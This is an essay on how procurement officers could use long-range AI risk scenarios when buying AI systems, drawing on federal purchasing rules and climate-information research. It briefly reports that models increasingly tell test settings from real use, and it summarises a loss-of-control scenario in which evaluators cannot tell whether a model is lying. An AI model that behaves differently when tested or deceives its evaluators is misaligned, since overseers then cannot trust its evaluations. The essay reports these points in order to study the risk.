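# Turning long-range AI risk scenarios into purchasing decisions

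## The purchasing decision and the risk scenario

Procurement is how an organisation buys goods and services from outside suppliers. Public bodies and companies now buy AI systems this way, such as assistants that draft letters or agents that operate a computer for an employee. The procurement officer (a "contracting officer" in US federal law) runs the purchase from stating the need to closing the contract. The supplier is often a reseller or a software house, and a different company, the developer, trained the model inside the product.

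Long-range AI risk analysis is a separate activity with different readers. Researchers and governments study how AI could develop over several years and what harm could follow, up to catastrophic risk, meaning harm that is society-wide or larger and hard or impossible to reverse. Two of the main analyses appeared in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is part of a series that governments started after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible futures for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Both groups wrote for policymakers, not for someone who must award a contract this month.

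### What the officer can change at each stage

US federal purchasing is a convenient guide because its limits are explicit, and most of them are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) or the statutes behind it. Companies go through roughly the same stages with fewer legal limits, though a small company often has to accept the supplier's terms.

A purchase begins with a need, such as answering letters faster. The purchasing officer can then ask whether meeting it requires an AI agent, how much the agent may do without a person's approval, and who will do the work if the office has to switch it off. Risks are easiest to avoid at this stage because nobody has made any commitments. The main limit is funding. A federal officer may not commit funds that Congress has not appropriated, and under the "bona fide needs" rule, an annual appropriation can pay only for genuine needs of that year.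 Protection against something that might happen in 2030 is hard to justify under that rule unless the officer can tie it to the system going into service now.

During market research, the officer asks suppliers what they sell, which developer's model their product uses, how often that model changes and what test results exist. The answers are not binding, but the officer may not give one supplier information that its competitors lack. The FAR rewrite now under way would move market research from its own part into acquisition planning, according to ASA's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

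The officer then writes the requirements, which bids must satisfy and the buyer must be able to check. "The system shall not contribute to a loss of human control" doesn't work as a requirement, because no bidder could prove it. The officer could instead write "The system shall halt all running tasks within 60 seconds of a stop command," which the buyer can test. A US agency may restrict competition only as far as necessary to meet its needs, and bidders can protest requirements they find excessive. In the European Union, requirements must also relate to the subject matter of the contract, so an officer buying software to answer letters will struggle to justify questions about the developer's general conduct.

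According to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, US rule-writers have proposed that a central register continue to keep facts about a company that stay the same from one purchase to the next. Officers would ask for facts about a particular purchase in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Most of what matters about an AI system (its model, permissions and tests) varies with the product, so the officer would probably have to ask about it every time.

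Once bids arrive, the officer scores them against the factors in the solicitation. Safety evidence can count for a lot or very little, but the officer must announce the factors and their relative importance beforehand and may not add one later, even in response to alarming news. An agency might also use AI to score bids. No federal acquisition rule covers that yet, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

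Clauses are the terms that bind the supplier or buyer after the contract is awarded. The officer can use them to require the supplier to give notice before the model changes, to report incidents, or to keep logs and let an auditor inspect them. For commercial products, US officers have long had to use mostly terms that are customary in the market. A clause binds only the company that signs it, so a reseller's promise about another company's model is worth little unless the developer has made the reseller the same promise.

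Before paying, the officer can run an acceptance test, but can reject the system only if it fails to meet a requirement in the contract. The test catches fewer problems than it would with ordinary software. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, and that a model's performance before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be afterwards.

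For the remaining years, the officer manages the contract by reading incident reports and withholding payment for missed service levels. The officer can also agree changes with the supplier, but a change that makes the contract substantially different from the one bidders competed for needs a new competition. This limit matters more than usual with AI because a developer may replace the model several times during one contract. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies review incidents, model updates and "procurement dependencies" on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months.

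Many federal service contracts run for a base year plus up to four option years. At each renewal, the contracting officer can let the option lapse, which gives some leverage, but can only exercise it as written. A safeguard left out of a 2026 contract will still be missing in 2029 unless the supplier agrees to an amendment, which it will probably charge for.

The officer has to prepare for exit before signing the contract. A US agency can end a contract for its own convenience and pay for the work done so far, but a company can usually do so only if it negotiated that right. In practice, neither can easily leave unless it can get its data back in a usable form, has a substitute, and has the money to run both systems side by side for a while.

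### What the long-range analyses contain

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- Malicious use: people turn AI to fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks or the development of biological and chemical weapons.
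- Malfunctions: these range from fabricated information and faulty code to loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.
- Systemic risks: widespread use affects jobs, or weakens people's ability to make informed choices.

The evidence behind these groups is uneven. Fraudsters have used cloned voices to get victims to transfer money, but for harms that depend on future capabilities the authors rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. This leads to what they call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A procurement officer faces the same dilemma and must decide by the signing date. A contract that requires the wrong test, or no test, can stay in force for five years.

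Hobbs and colleagues focus on capabilities and mostly leave harms aside. They used published research, interviews with nine experts and extrapolated trends to build four scenarios for mid-2030. Their most concrete measure is task length, meaning the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI system completes more than half the time.

| Scenario for mid-2030 | Assumption about task length | Software engineering | Navigating websites | What people still do |
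|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 figure | 4 hours | 4 minutes | Prompt in detail, supply context, review |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour | Define tasks clearly, review important decisions |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | 14 days | Give high-level directions and set bounds |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | Collaborate where necessary |

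An officer buying an agent to fill in web forms would find a range from four minutes to over a month, which is too wide to base a specification on. The officer also needs to know how long a "day" is. The first row implies a 2025 figure of about two hours for software. Doubling that every seven months until mid-2030 gives roughly 570 hours, which is 24 days of 24 hours or about 70 eight-hour working days. The last column is probably more useful to a buyer than the numbers, because it is relevant to how many people the office will need to supervise the system.

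Each scenario also comes with an account of how it could happen, arguments for and against it, and a historical parallel. For Progress Stalls, the parallel is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The experts interviewed mostly expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but with low confidence, and all of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

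### Scenario, forecast, risk assessment, worst case

A long-range scenario is a description of events over several years, offered as plausible. Hobbs and colleagues state that theirs are "not predictions" and assign no probabilities. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes the purpose as finding a course of action that can withstand a range of future conditions. A scenario may therefore be useful for testing a plan even if the future turns out differently.

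A forecast attaches a probability and a date to an outcome, so anyone can check it later. Bengio and colleagues print forecasts alongside the OECD scenarios. In one, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This suggests that the experts expected slower progress than occurred, though one early result can't refute a 50% forecast.

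The numbers inside a scenario can go out of date just as fast. AI agents on sale in December 2026 write and test software, operate other programs, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. No model leads at everything. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026, but not on software engineering. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that, as early as March, the evaluation group METR had estimated the task length of an early Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

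Even the low end of that interval is twice the 2030 software figure in Progress Stalls. Progress could still plateau, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for a plateau after rapid progress until 2027, but it would now be higher than the one in their table. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and well specified, and the human comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer who lacks the context of the job, so 16 hours is not equivalent to two days of an experienced employee's work.

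A risk assessment identifies what could go wrong with a particular system in a particular use, how likely and how bad that is, and what to do about it. Officers know it well, often as a register with a score for each risk. They cannot fill the register by copying risks from the *International AI Safety Report*, which warns that including a risk does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of policy action.

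A worst case is the most damaging outcome that a set of assumptions allows, and it may be very unlikely. AI scenarios are not all worst cases, though readers sometimes treat them that way. Progress Stalls is clearly not one, and Progress Accelerates describes very capable systems without specifying any harm. A purchasing officer who made this mistake and wrote every requirement for the worst case would get very high bids, or none.

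Some scenarios are written as stories. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional developer as it rapidly automates AI research, and has two alternative endings. It gives dates for events, so readers can check parts of it against what happens. Around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the forum commenter tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the best result on a coding benchmark was 75%, while the story's timeline had it at 85% by the end of the month.

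*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar form to examine whether the US government could detect and handle an emergency. In its loss-of-control story, a new model speeds up a company's AI research tenfold, and the company deploys the model internally because it fears a less cautious competitor. The company's evaluators doubt they could tell if the model were lying. Some worried employees would alert the government but don't know whom to contact. Buyers appear only as background, in the details that chatbots and agents have over 500 million users and that many businesses are integrating AI. The paper's ten recommendations include hotlines, resident auditors at developers and emergency drills, but none concerns what the government buys.

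Side by side, the documents differ in almost every respect that matters for drafting a contract.

| Document | Unit | Time span | Actors | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation with draft contract | Price, response time, error rate, days of notice | Delivery date to end of last option year | One buyer, one supplier | None; a bid complies or it doesn't |
| Bengio and colleagues | Incidents, study results, benchmark scores | Evidence to December 2025, outlook to 2030 | Developers, malicious users, policymakers | Percentages for some capability forecasts |
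| Hobbs and colleagues | Task length; scores from 1 to 5 on nine capabilities | To mid-2030 | AI systems in general, developers, investors | None assigned |
| Wasil and colleagues | Events in a plot; speed-up of AI research | One emergency, undated | One developer, its staff, federal officials | "Plausibility", without a number |

An officer would need to do further work before moving any cell from the lower rows into the top one. Researchers call this a usability gap, meaning the difference between information its producers think useful and information its users can apply in a decision. Xavier comes closer than most to closing it. His framework for public institutions should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, but it does not include contract wording.

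### The scenario date falls inside the contract

The time spans in the table overlap more than the phrase "long-range" suggests. A five-year contract signed in December 2026 ends in December 2031, about a year and a half after the mid-2030 date of the OECD scenarios. If the contract has a base year and four one-year options, mid-2030 falls in the third option year. The officer, or a successor, will decide on that option in late 2029, on terms written in 2026. The events of *AI 2027* would fall largely in the base year.

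Procurement rules change at a similar pace. US agencies already issue solicitations and contracts with terms from the FAR rewrite, according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*, and formal rulemaking began on 23 June 2026. The proposed rules include a comprehensive review at least every four years, according to the White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026). A rule that takes effect around the end of 2026 could go without that review until the end of 2030, after the date of all four OECD scenarios. An officer who wants different terms if 2030 turns out unlike 2026 has to write them into the contract before signing, or rely on the supplier to agree to them later.

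## Why useful risk analysis goes unused

An officer can have a good analysis of 2030 in December 2026 and still sign a contract without using it. Social scientists have studied the same problem with climate information for more than twenty years, in water utilities, farms and planning offices where people received forecasts and carried on as before. Their explanations are fairly detailed, but nearly all of the evidence concerns climate. Studies of AI buyers provide similar evidence for some of the findings, while others apply to AI only by analogy.

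### Useful and usable

*Narrowing the climate information usability gap* (Lemos, Kirchhoff and Ramprasad, 2012) calls information useful if its producers hope it will serve a decision, and usable if users know they can apply it. Producers often supply useful information that isn't usable because they don't know how the user decides, for example which documents the user must consult or by what date. Some users also expect more from the information than it can give, and others ignore material that would have helped them.

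In their model, all information starts out as potentially useful and becomes usable when users take it up into a decision. Taken literally, this makes every unused report unusable, including one that an officer understands perfectly but has no permission to act on. It seems better to keep to the narrower sense of "usable", that the user could apply the information, so that lack of permission remains a separate explanation for why a report goes unused.

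Lemos and colleagues trace usability to three factors:

- Fit is how well users think the information matches their needs and their ability to act on it. Accuracy, timing and relevance all affect it.
- Interplay is how new information gets on with the knowledge and routines that users already rely on. It can help, when the new complements the old, or hurt, when people have built their professional identity around established practice.
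- Interaction is the amount and quality of contact between producers and users. Contact builds trust, and it can also improve the other two factors, for instance when a user learns what a model cannot predict.

The factors also change over time. A drought or a new director can make an unchanged forecast fit a decision it did not fit a year earlier.

Most of the evidence behind the model comes from seasonal climate forecasts, which look a few months ahead. Lemos and colleagues use these forecasts as a stand-in for longer projections, whose use researchers had rarely evaluated. Applying the model to AI scenarios therefore relies on two analogies, one from months to years and another from climate to AI.

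*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes three qualities that decision-makers demand of expert information before they will act on it. Salience is relevance to a choice they have to make. Credibility means they find the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy means they regard the process behind it as fair and respectful of their concerns. Each audience judges these qualities for itself, so a report can be salient to a legislator but irrelevant to a buyer. People who cannot check the science themselves judge credibility by proxies, such as who took part and which organisation published the result.

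According to Cash and colleagues, information has to be sufficiently salient, credible and legitimate, and a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortfall in another. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, because its scientists had asked questions that mattered little to the parties to the biodiversity convention. Improving one quality can also weaken another. Involving decision-makers in choosing the questions raises salience, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has biased the science.

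The *International AI Safety Report* probably clears the thresholds for credibility and legitimacy with governments because it involves many experts and international nominees. It has little salience for procurement officers because it was written for policymakers. If the threshold argument holds for AI, adding more experts or countries would not affect purchasing decisions. Inviting officers and suppliers to help choose the report's questions might do more, but it would make the report somewhat less credible because suppliers have products to sell.

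### Blame and routine

US water managers have had seasonal forecasts for decades and mostly decline to use them. When asked why in *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005), managers usually blamed poor reliability. But they could seldom show that they knew how well the forecasts had performed, and they did not consistently say how reliable forecasts would need to be. It is therefore doubtful that poor reliability is the real reason.

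A survey from the same year, *Feeling at risk matters* (O'Connor, Yarnal and colleagues, 2005), supports the same conclusion. Among managers of community water systems in South Carolina and Pennsylvania, those who thought the forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than those who thought them unreliable. This suggests that doubts about reliability were not the main obstacle.

Lemos and colleagues, drawing on work by Rayner and his co-authors, offer a different explanation, which is that managers feared blame. If they departed from established practice and a decision based on climate information turned out badly, they might face undue criticism. A manager who runs short of water after releasing some because of a forecast has to defend both the release and the forecast, whereas one who followed the usual procedure can point to the procedure.

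Managers also put the decision off. In *Are forecasts still for wimps?*, Lach and Rayner look back on the original interviews and describe a "domestication" of the forecasts, in which managers postponed using them for about 15 years, until researchers had refined them. An officer could treat AI scenarios the same way, taking each year's newer scenarios as a reason to wait while still signing contracts.

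Tailoring the information doesn't always help. In the US Southwest, researchers built customised climate information into the models that water systems already used. Lemos and colleagues report that managers left it unused because they relied on more established sources, such as environmental impact statements. This is a failure of interplay, since the researchers had done a good deal of work on fit.

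In Western Australia, fear of blame instead encouraged water managers to use climate information. Water supply was under severe strain, and managers came to think that ignoring the information was riskier for them than using it. They believed many of the people they served would find it unacceptable "if a known risk to supply was ignored in earlier planning."

Scarcity does not always have that effect. *Rhythms of prediction in South Australian water resource management* describes users who know about seasonal outlooks but treat them as background and seldom use them directly in decisions. The Millennium Drought had led to changes in water rights and technology that let agricultural users concentrate on real-time monitoring and forecasts three to five days ahead, so the crisis shortened their planning horizon. The two Australian cases don't contradict each other, because farmers and water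 utilities make different decisions. But they suggest that a serious AI incident could push buyers to improve monitoring of the systems they already have without changing their planning for 2030.

### More contact, better data

If interaction helps, analysts and users could meet in person, but this is expensive, and there are far more users than analysts. *The Closer, the Better?* (Lemos, Wolske and colleagues, 2019) reports two randomised experiments at the University of Michigan that tested whether meeting in person is necessary.

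In the first study, 46 graduate students learned to use an online tool that shows city planners past climate data and projections. A scientist taught 11 of them in person and 16 in a live webinar, while 19 worked alone from written instructions and recorded videos. The in-person and webinar groups did not differ significantly on any measure, so the researchers pooled them. On a quiz with 19 correct answers, the students taught by the scientist averaged 17.1 and the self-guided students 15.8. The self-guided group also found the tool harder to learn and wanted more guidance. The two groups gave the data similar ratings for credibility and for the risk of basing city decisions on it.

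The second experiment included a decision. Each of 156 students played the manager of a drinking-water utility on Lake Erie, where toxic algae were a growing problem, and chose among five levels of investment. Spending more would protect the city better but waste money if few blooms occurred. Four to eight days later, the students heard a scientist explain how climate change might affect the algae, either in person (55 students), in a live webinar (50) or in a recording (51), and then chose again. Most kept their original plan, and the format made no significant difference to how much students changed their choices.

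Live contact made a difference to one rating. Students who watched the recording thought rainfall projections from climate models suited their decision less well than the other two groups did. The scientist had described the link between rainfall and algae as less certain than that between temperature and algae, so live contact may matter most when the information is uncertain. Projections of AI progress are at least that uncertain, which is some reason to think officers would get more from a live briefing than from a PDF.

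Every group received the information, so these results don't show that it is useless for decisions. They are also weak evidence about officers. The students met the scientist only once and had no jobs to lose, so they didn't have the fear of blame that seems to have held back real water managers. The experiments do support a webinar as an inexpensive first step, since it did about as well as a meeting.

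Climate agencies have responded to the usability gap by setting up climate services, which are meant to make climate information useful, usable and used. *Climate services promise better decisions but mainly focus on better data* (Findlater, Webber et al., 2021) draws on interviews with 27 experts about public-sector climate services. It found that the services concentrate on products and neglect the process of using them. Providers also rely on broad assumptions about what users want, and they tend to estimate a product's economic value without checking whether anyone's decisions improved. Projects that involve users directly can also focus on information over its use. *Typologies of climate service co-creation approaches in practice* (Nyamakura, Masih et al., 2025) classed 21 of 33 co-creation cases as "information-intensive", meaning that the participants were mainly concerned with producing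 useful information.

Producers of AI risk analysis could easily judge their work by how detailed it is rather than by its effect on purchasing. They know how to produce a more detailed capability forecast or add a fifth scenario, and colleagues will recognise the improvement. It is harder to find out whether any office wrote a different contract as a result, but only that would show an effect on purchasing.

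### What AI buyers do with the information they have

Two interview studies show how public buyers handle information about AI. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (2023), Autio, Cummings and colleagues interviewed 11 US state and federal officials between January and March 2022, then tested a draft on 25 more in two workshops. Google Cloud funded the work. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so the study is now mostly of historical interest. Because most interviewees knew the technology well, the study probably understates how lost an ordinary procurement officer felt.

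For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They recruited through professional contacts, and most of the cities were large, with more staff than most local governments have. Both studies deal with present problems such as bias, privacy and accuracy, so applying their findings to long-range scenarios is an inference.

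The most telling example of poor fit comes from a privacy specialist, who told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks suppliers for a model's R-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in the data the model explains. The suppliers provide the figure in time, but nobody in the department knows whether it is good. Published guidance doesn't help, because the people who wrote it deliberately left such thresholds to each city. The city also can't easily compare bidders, because suppliers test on their own private datasets.

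Officials in the older study had a similar complaint about principles. They knew they were supposed to seek transparency and explainability, as Autio and colleagues found, but were frustrated that they had no tools for applying either. Eight of the 11 also said one of the biggest problems was that the AI poorly matched the task, because colleagues had not properly defined what they wanted to solve. If buyers struggle to use a figure about the product they are considering, they are unlikely to do better with one about AI in general, such as how quickly the length of tasks it can complete doubles.

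The city study is most informative about interplay, because routines that predate AI still determine which questions people ask. Reviewers in several cities checked AI as they would any software, for security, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Those checks rely on the software doing what its makers programmed it to do, which is often the main thing in doubt with AI. Some routines helped. Cities with a privacy programme extended it to AI, and one employee credited her office's "privacy lens" for her questions about training data and consent.

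Many purchases also bypass the routine. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal solicitation. Employees use free tools, pay for subscriptions with a government purchasing card, accept donations or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. Cities exempt cheap purchases from review to concentrate on risky ones, but they measure risk by price, so a free chatbot falls in the lowest risk category. A catastrophic-risk requirement in the standard solicitation template would therefore miss most of the AI these cities acquire.

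Fear of blame appears in the AI studies too, but there it concerns whether to buy AI at all. One official told Autio and colleagues that senior military commanders know Congress will call them to testify if a system fails, and that this deters them from adopting AI where they would be personally accountable. Another respondent in the military took the opposite view: "The risk of inaction is greater than the risk of action." Fear of blame may also lead officers who do buy AI to leave out unusual safety requirements, but that is an inference from the water managers.

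A purchasing officer may leave out a requirement that no other agency uses because it can bring a protest from a bidder or a higher price within weeks, and the officer's name is on the file. If the omission causes harm in 2030, the officer will probably have moved on and can say that the contract followed the standard template. The Western Australian case suggests that an auditor or legislator might reverse this by asking why the contract ignored a risk that governments had already published.

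Sellers talk to buyers more than anyone else does. Sales representatives strongly influenced what city employees believed about AI, and suppliers often left out basic facts unless asked. One team buying a chatbot never considered that it might give false answers, and the supplier did not mention the risk. Other suppliers refused to answer questions, citing intellectual property.

Some evidence suggests that contact with independent experts helps. Johnson and colleagues shared teaching materials with the cities after interviewing them, and report that these conversations often prompted cities to revise their purchasing practices or join a peer network. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the researchers are describing their own influence on cities that had agreed to talk to them, and they had no comparison group.

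The peer networks may matter more than the individual conversations. The GovAI Coalition, which local governments formed, publishes a factsheet of questions for suppliers and an addendum of contract terms, and most of the seven cities planned to adopt the items they cared about. This resembles what Lemos and colleagues call wholesaling, where producers serve an organisation that influences many users. Too few people write AI scenarios to brief every procurement officer, but they could brief the staff who maintain a shared template.

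### Understanding or discretion

Officers may understand the scenarios well enough but lack the discretion, staff or mandate to act on them. In that case, better information wouldn't change what they do, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. Translating scenarios into contract language would be wasted effort, and the remedy would be to change the rules or the budget.

The studies of buyers offer considerable support for this. In one city, an AI review was compulsory before purchase, and the IT director turned a product down when its supplier told her that basic performance information was proprietary. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. Federal and state officials were unsure whose job it was to oversee an AI system after purchase, and one state official said the office could not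 buy AI at all without reliable expertise. Lemos and colleagues themselves list lack of discretion, legal limits and short staffing among the barriers to using climate information.

But the first half of the rival explanation, that officers understand the risks, seems doubtful. One city procurement specialist told Johnson and colleagues, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." She meant today's risks, so even fewer officers probably understand loss-of-control scenarios. Discretion alone isn't enough either. City employees have the most freedom when they buy below the price threshold, yet they accept the supplier's terms unchanged on those purchases. But a small customer has little bargaining power, so this comparison is weak evidence.

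Rüsenberg and Fleischhut (2026), in *A behavioral change approach to understanding true demand for future climate information*, offer a way to distinguish the explanations. They held four online focus groups with 24 experts on German farming and forestry and asked about decadal predictions, which cover about the next ten years. Apart from two modellers who used climate predictions in their research, none of the experts used predictions on timescales from weeks to a decade. Rüsenberg and Fleischhut argue that demand for information may be hidden, for different reasons, or may not exist. The last column below extends their approach to AI by analogy.

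| Demand | What is missing | In German farming and forestry | Possible counterpart in AI purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Knowledge or skill | Advisers can't turn a forecast into a recommendation | An officer doesn't see that a scenario affects how many supervisors the office will need |
| Blocked | Money, rules, time or materials | A farmer who wants to grow sunflowers has no value chain for them | An officer drafts a clause and the legal office removes it |
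| Unexpressed | Motivation | Interest in adaptation fades when the weather returns to normal | An officer never asks, because the last contract caused no trouble |
| Absent | Nothing | Growing a variety of crops spreads the risk without a forecast | A short contract with an easy exit already covers the risk |

The experts thought that outside constraints such as cost, regulation and the supply of suitable plants currently mattered more than better information. This favours the rival explanation, at least for farms and forests. But the experts were advisers and researchers judging other people's decisions, and one of the four groups had only three members. On the last row, Rüsenberg and Fleischhut point out that simple rules sometimes beat elaborate ones when the future is very uncertain, so an officer who ignores the scenarios may be deciding sensibly.

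On present evidence, AI buyers probably have both problems, and the mix varies by office. In a small city that doesn't know what to ask, demand is masked. In a federal agency with lawyers and technical reviewers, demand is more likely to be blocked by legal limits on what its officers may require.

An experiment could separate the two. Suppose a few hundred procurement officers each draft requirements and clauses for the same fictional purchase of an AI agent that processes applications. All of them receive a summary of long-range scenarios, and half also receive model clauses. Half of each group work under their ordinary rules, and the other half learn that their agency has approved the extra cost and will support them if a bidder protests. A short quiz afterwards checks whether they understood the scenarios.

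If unusable information is the obstacle, the model clauses should lead to more safety terms under both sets of rules. If officers understand the scenarios and only lack discretion, most should pass the quiz, and the approval should lead to more safety terms while the clauses add little. If drafts change only among officers who got both the clauses and the approval, that would mean either obstacle is enough to stop them, and a reform aimed at one alone would appear to fail.

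Reading procurement files would be a cheaper way to test whether officers lack discretion or understanding. If they lack discretion, safety terms should appear in early drafts and disappear after legal review or negotiation, whereas if they lack understanding, the terms should never appear. Experienced officers may not bother to draft terms they expect lawyers to strike out, so researchers would also have to interview some of them.

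The way interviewers ask the question will affect the answer. In the survey before the German focus groups, experts gave widely differing answers about which climate indicators they needed. Once they had talked through what the climate might do, they became much more specific and tied their wishes to decisions about irrigation, crops and planting dates. A questionnaire that asks officers what AI risk information they need may therefore find little demand. Asking them to suppose that by the third option year the agent can work unattended for a week, and then asking what they would want the contract to let them do, would probably work better.

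## Downscaling in climate science and its limits as a model for AI

When officers are asked to suppose that an agent can work unattended for a week, someone still has to work out what that would mean in their own office. Climate planners have the same problem when they have a projection for the whole planet and need a figure for one valley. They use downscaling, which derives local detail from a coarse global model. Downscaling seems an obvious template for turning an AI scenario into a specification, although climate scientists disagree about how far to trust its results.

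A global climate model's grid is too coarse to show the climate of a single valley town. The model divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates one value per cell for each variable, such as temperature or wind. *Linking Global to Regional Climate Change* (Doblas-Reyes, Sörensson and colleagues, 2021), a chapter for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives a typical cell width of 100 to 200 km for one recent generation of models. The finest scale at which those models simulate air movements realistically is three to five times the cell width.

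### Two ways to downscale

Dynamical downscaling puts a second, finer model inside the global one:

1. Researchers run a global model over many decades with assumed greenhouse gas emissions.
2. They choose a region and set up a regional model with cells 10 to 50 km wide and a more detailed map of its mountains and coasts.
3. At the edges of the region, they feed in the global model's values for wind, temperature and humidity as the simulation proceeds. These values are the boundary conditions.
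4. The regional model calculates the weather inside the region from similar physical equations.

Downscaling helps largely because the regional model has more detailed terrain. Air that crossed a smoothed-out plateau in the global model now meets a mountain range, rises, cools and drops its rain on the correct side. But downscaling doesn't reliably correct errors in the incoming air from the global model, and the regional results usually don't feed back into that model.

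Statistical downscaling uses a region's past observations instead of a regional model. Researchers fit a transfer function, a formula that links large-scale conditions to local measurements, and then apply it to the global model's projections. The numbers below are invented, and real fits use far more data.

| Winter | Regional average (°C) | Town (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.6 |
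| 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 3.0 |

The averages are 4 °C for the region and 0 °C for the town. To find the slope of the best-fitting line, multiply each winter's two distances from these averages and add up the products, which gives 15. Then divide by the sum of the squared regional distances, which is 10. The slope is 1.5, and the transfer function is:

town = 1.5 × region − 6

The town's temperature varies more than the region's because the snow around it melts in mild winters, and bare ground absorbs more sunlight. If a global model projects a regional average of 8 °C for the 2070s, the function gives 6.0 °C for the town. But the record contains no regional average above 6 °C. If all the snow has melted by the time the regional average reaches 6 °C, the extra warming stops there. The town then warms degree for degree with the region and reaches only 5.0 °C.

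Suppose the global model also runs 1 °C too warm, so the region actually reaches 7 °C. The town ends up at 4.0 °C, and the function is wrong by 2 °C even though it matched every past winter to within 0.2 °C.

Doblas-Reyes and colleagues list the conditions for this kind of projection to work. The global model must get the large-scale inputs right, and those inputs must capture the effect of greenhouse gases. The formula must hold outside the range of the data, and the local variable must not feed back significantly on the rest. Researchers often call the conditions about the future the "stationarity assumption," which a good fit to the past can't confirm.

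### What observation still fixes

In a 2012 article, Roger Pielke Sr. and Robert Wilby asked what the point of regional downscaling was. They started from a classification by Castro and colleagues, which distinguishes four uses of downscaling by what goes into the regional model.

| Use | What goes into the regional model | What observation still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast for the next few days | The region's observed state now, and a global analysis of observed data | The starting state and the edges |
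| Simulation of regional climate | Typically a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from measurements | The edges |
| Seasonal forecast | A global forecast that uses observed surface conditions, such as sea temperatures | The sea surface |
| Projection for decades ahead | A global projection that uses assumed greenhouse gas emissions | The terrain |

Each row relies less on observations than the one above. A simulation gradually loses the influence of its starting state, so for anything longer than a weather forecast, the conditions at the edges of the simulated region matter most. A reanalysis supplies edge conditions close to what really happened, which is why Pielke and Wilby treat simulations that use one as an upper limit on the skill of seasonal and multidecadal downscaling. In a projection for decades ahead, the global model has to calculate the oceans, ice and vegetation as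 well as the atmosphere.

Weather forecasters also learn within days whether they were right. If a city builds a reservoir based on a climate projection for 2070, nobody can check the projection in time to correct the reservoir.

### The argument against local prediction

Pielke and Wilby give several reasons why downscaling cannot make multidecadal projections more accurate:

- An accurate prediction requires a global model that includes every major influence on the climate and every major feedback. Current models leave some out.
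- Global models cannot skilfully simulate how large circulation patterns, such as El Niño and the South Asian monsoon, affect regions over decades.
- A regional model takes in the global model's errors at its edges, keeps them and may amplify them.
- The regional model usually cannot influence the global one. Evaporation from the Eurasian continent supplies about 80% of China's water resources, for example, so a model that covers too small an area will miss connections that matter.
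- The boundary conditions ought to contain regional detail, but the global model is too coarse to provide it.

They conclude that multidecadal dynamical downscaling is no more accurate than spreading the global model's values over a finer map. CSAG quotes their advice not to present the results as more than "a subset of possible future climate risks."

Pielke and Wilby do see a use for the results in sensitivity tests. A water utility could run several downscaled futures through its reservoir model and find the loss of rainfall at which supply fails. That threshold depends mainly on the reservoir and the demand for water, so it is worth knowing even if none of the futures happens. A prediction that rainfall will fall 12% by 2060 is much riskier to use, because a utility that builds for 12% will waste money or run short of water if the figure is wrong.

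The point about errors at the edges is hard to dispute. Requiring models to include every major influence seems too strict, because an omission only matters if it affects the quantity the planner needs. The reasons show how errors get in, but not that the errors always outweigh the added local detail, so each case has to be checked.

### Where the detail holds up

Regional modellers coordinate much of their work through CORDEX, an international downscaling programme. According to CORDEX's *What is regional downscaling?*, global models are reliable at scales of about 1,000 by 1,000 km, an area that can include both mountains and coastal plains. People have to adapt to floods and droughts on a much smaller scale. This explains why planners want local detail, but it isn't evidence that the detail downscaling produces is accurate.

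Doblas-Reyes and colleagues provide some of that evidence. They have very high confidence that regional models improve the representation of many weather phenomena, especially in mountains and other varied terrain. They also warn that finer output does not guarantee an improvement, and that there may be too few measurements to check high-resolution results.

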